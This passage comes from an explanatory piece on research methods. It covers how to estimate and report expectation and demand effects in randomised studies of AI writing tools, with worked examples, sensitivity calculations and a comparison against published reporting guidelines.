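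### Why adjusting for expectation can mislead

Adjusting statistically for measured expectations can give a wrong estimate of the tool's own effect, even in a perfectly randomised study, because the researcher assigned the tool at random but not the expectations.

Suppose that, in a different version of the briefing-note study, expectations have no effect on marks and the tool adds 16 points for everyone. Half the workers in each group are skilled writers, who score 60 without the tool, and the other half score 40. Only the skilled writers expect a good mark without the tool, but everyone expects one with it.

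| | Expect a good mark | Do not expect a good mark |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 (skilled writers only) | 40 (less skilled writers only) |
| Tool | 66 (everyone) | Nobody |

Among people who expect a good mark, those with the tool score only 6 points more than those without it (66 versus 60). This comparison is unfair because those with the tool include the less skilled writers and those without it do not.

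A mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that works through expectation and a part that does not, makes the same mistake:

- In the control group, people who expect a good mark score 20 points more than people who don't.
- The tool raises the share who expect a good mark from 50% to 100%.
- The analysis therefore credits expectation with 20 × 0.5 = 10 points and the tool with the other 6.

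In this example, the true effect is 0 for expectation and 16 for the tool. Adjusting for writing skill would correct the estimates here, but in a real study researchers would have to measure everything that affects both expectations and marks. The error can also go the other way. If weaker writers expect the most from an AI, an adjustment may hide a real expectation effect.

Expectations that researchers measure before they assign groups are safer to use, because the tool cannot have changed them. Researchers can check whether the gain is larger among people who were already optimistic about AI, although those people may differ in other ways. Mummolo and Peterson took a similar precaution when they tested whether people who guess a study's hypothesis produce larger effects. They classified participants by their guesses in one experiment and compared their results in the next, because the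 treatment could have affected guesses made in the same experiment and biased the comparison.

A study can better estimate the effect of expectation by randomly assigning descriptions of the tool. Suppose tool users given a favourable description forecast marks 5 points higher than those given an unfavourable one, and score 1.5 points higher. Each extra point of expectation then adds 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 points to the mark. If the tool group's average forecast is 20 points above the control group's, expectation accounts for about 20 × 0.3 = 6 of the 16 points gained.

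This calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the forecast and that the description changes marks only by changing expectations. The second assumption fails if people also learn from the favourable description what the tool is good for. The estimate is also unreliable if the description barely changes the forecasts, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

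### How large would the expectation effect have to be?

Researchers who have no randomised descriptions can still calculate how large an expectation effect would have to be to overturn their result. If G is the measured gain and SE is its standard error:

- an expectation effect of G would reduce the gain to zero
- an expectation effect of G − 1.96 × SE would make the gain no longer statistically significant

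Dividing both numbers by the standard deviation of individual scores makes them comparable with those from other studies. In the briefing-note study, the gain is 16 points, the standard deviation is 15 and each group has 100 people. The standard error is 15 × √(2/100) = 2.1. The table compares this result with a 4-point gain from a larger study.

| Measured gain | People per group | Effect that would erase it | Effect that would make it non-significant |
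|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 100 | 16 points (1.07 standard deviations) | 11.8 points (0.79) |
| 4 points | 400 | 4 points (0.27) | 1.9 points (0.13) |

Whether effects of these sizes are plausible depends on the type of expectation. In the sham-AI experiments, the average benefit was probably no more than 0.15 standard deviations. Demand effects of the size suggested by the weak statements could shift each group by up to 0.13 standard deviations, which would change the difference between the groups by up to 0.26 if the shifts were in opposite directions. An effect of 0.26 would leave most of the 16-point gain but remove almost all of the 4-point one.

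Larger expectation effects are harder to rule out for people who have a working tool. In the original briefing-note example, belief added 6 points for these people, or 0.4 standard deviations. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the interval for the difference between an inflated and a deflated description reached about 0.8 standard deviations. An effect that large would be just enough to make the 16-point gain non-significant.

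The same calculation can be applied to a whole field's published estimates. Mummolo and Peterson found that effects were 6 percentage points larger among people who had correctly guessed the previous hypothesis. The difference was not statistically significant, but they assumed it was real and entirely due to demand. Because 38% of people had guessed correctly, demand would inflate the average effect by about 0.38 × 6 = 2.3 points. They rounded this up to 3 points and subtracted 3 from each of 40 published estimates. Four estimates that had not been significant changed sign, and two others lost their significance.

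### What to report

Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for trials of AI assistance. The guidelines cover blinding and effort well but include little about what participants expected. The table compares them with the information a reader needs to judge expectation effects.

| What a study should report | What Kelly and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| The exact words that introduced the study and the AI | Sharing all study materials, including instructions |
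| What each group expected for each outcome before starting | Attitudes to AI, motivation and confidence before assignment, but no forecasts of outcomes |
| Who knew which group each person was in | The same, for participants, staff, graders and analysts |
| How researchers hid AI use from graders, and whether graders could still detect it | Removing metadata and shuffling the work, but no test of whether this succeeded |
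| Time and effort in each group | Detailed logs of both |
| Participants' guesses about a hidden model, for each group | No blinding index or similar measure |
| Limits on demand effects | A warning that participants may guess the hypothesis, but no bounds |
| How large an expectation effect would overturn the result | Sensitivity analyses in general, but not this one |

Most of the missing items require only a few extra questions or a short calculation. Demand bounds normally require extra groups, but de Quidt and colleagues got similar results when the same people did a task first without a statement and then with one. Researchers could therefore add a short second task at the end of a study instead of recruiting more people. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may struggle to follow all their guidelines. Such a team could start with the forecasts and the sensitivity calculation,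 which add only a few minutes to each session.
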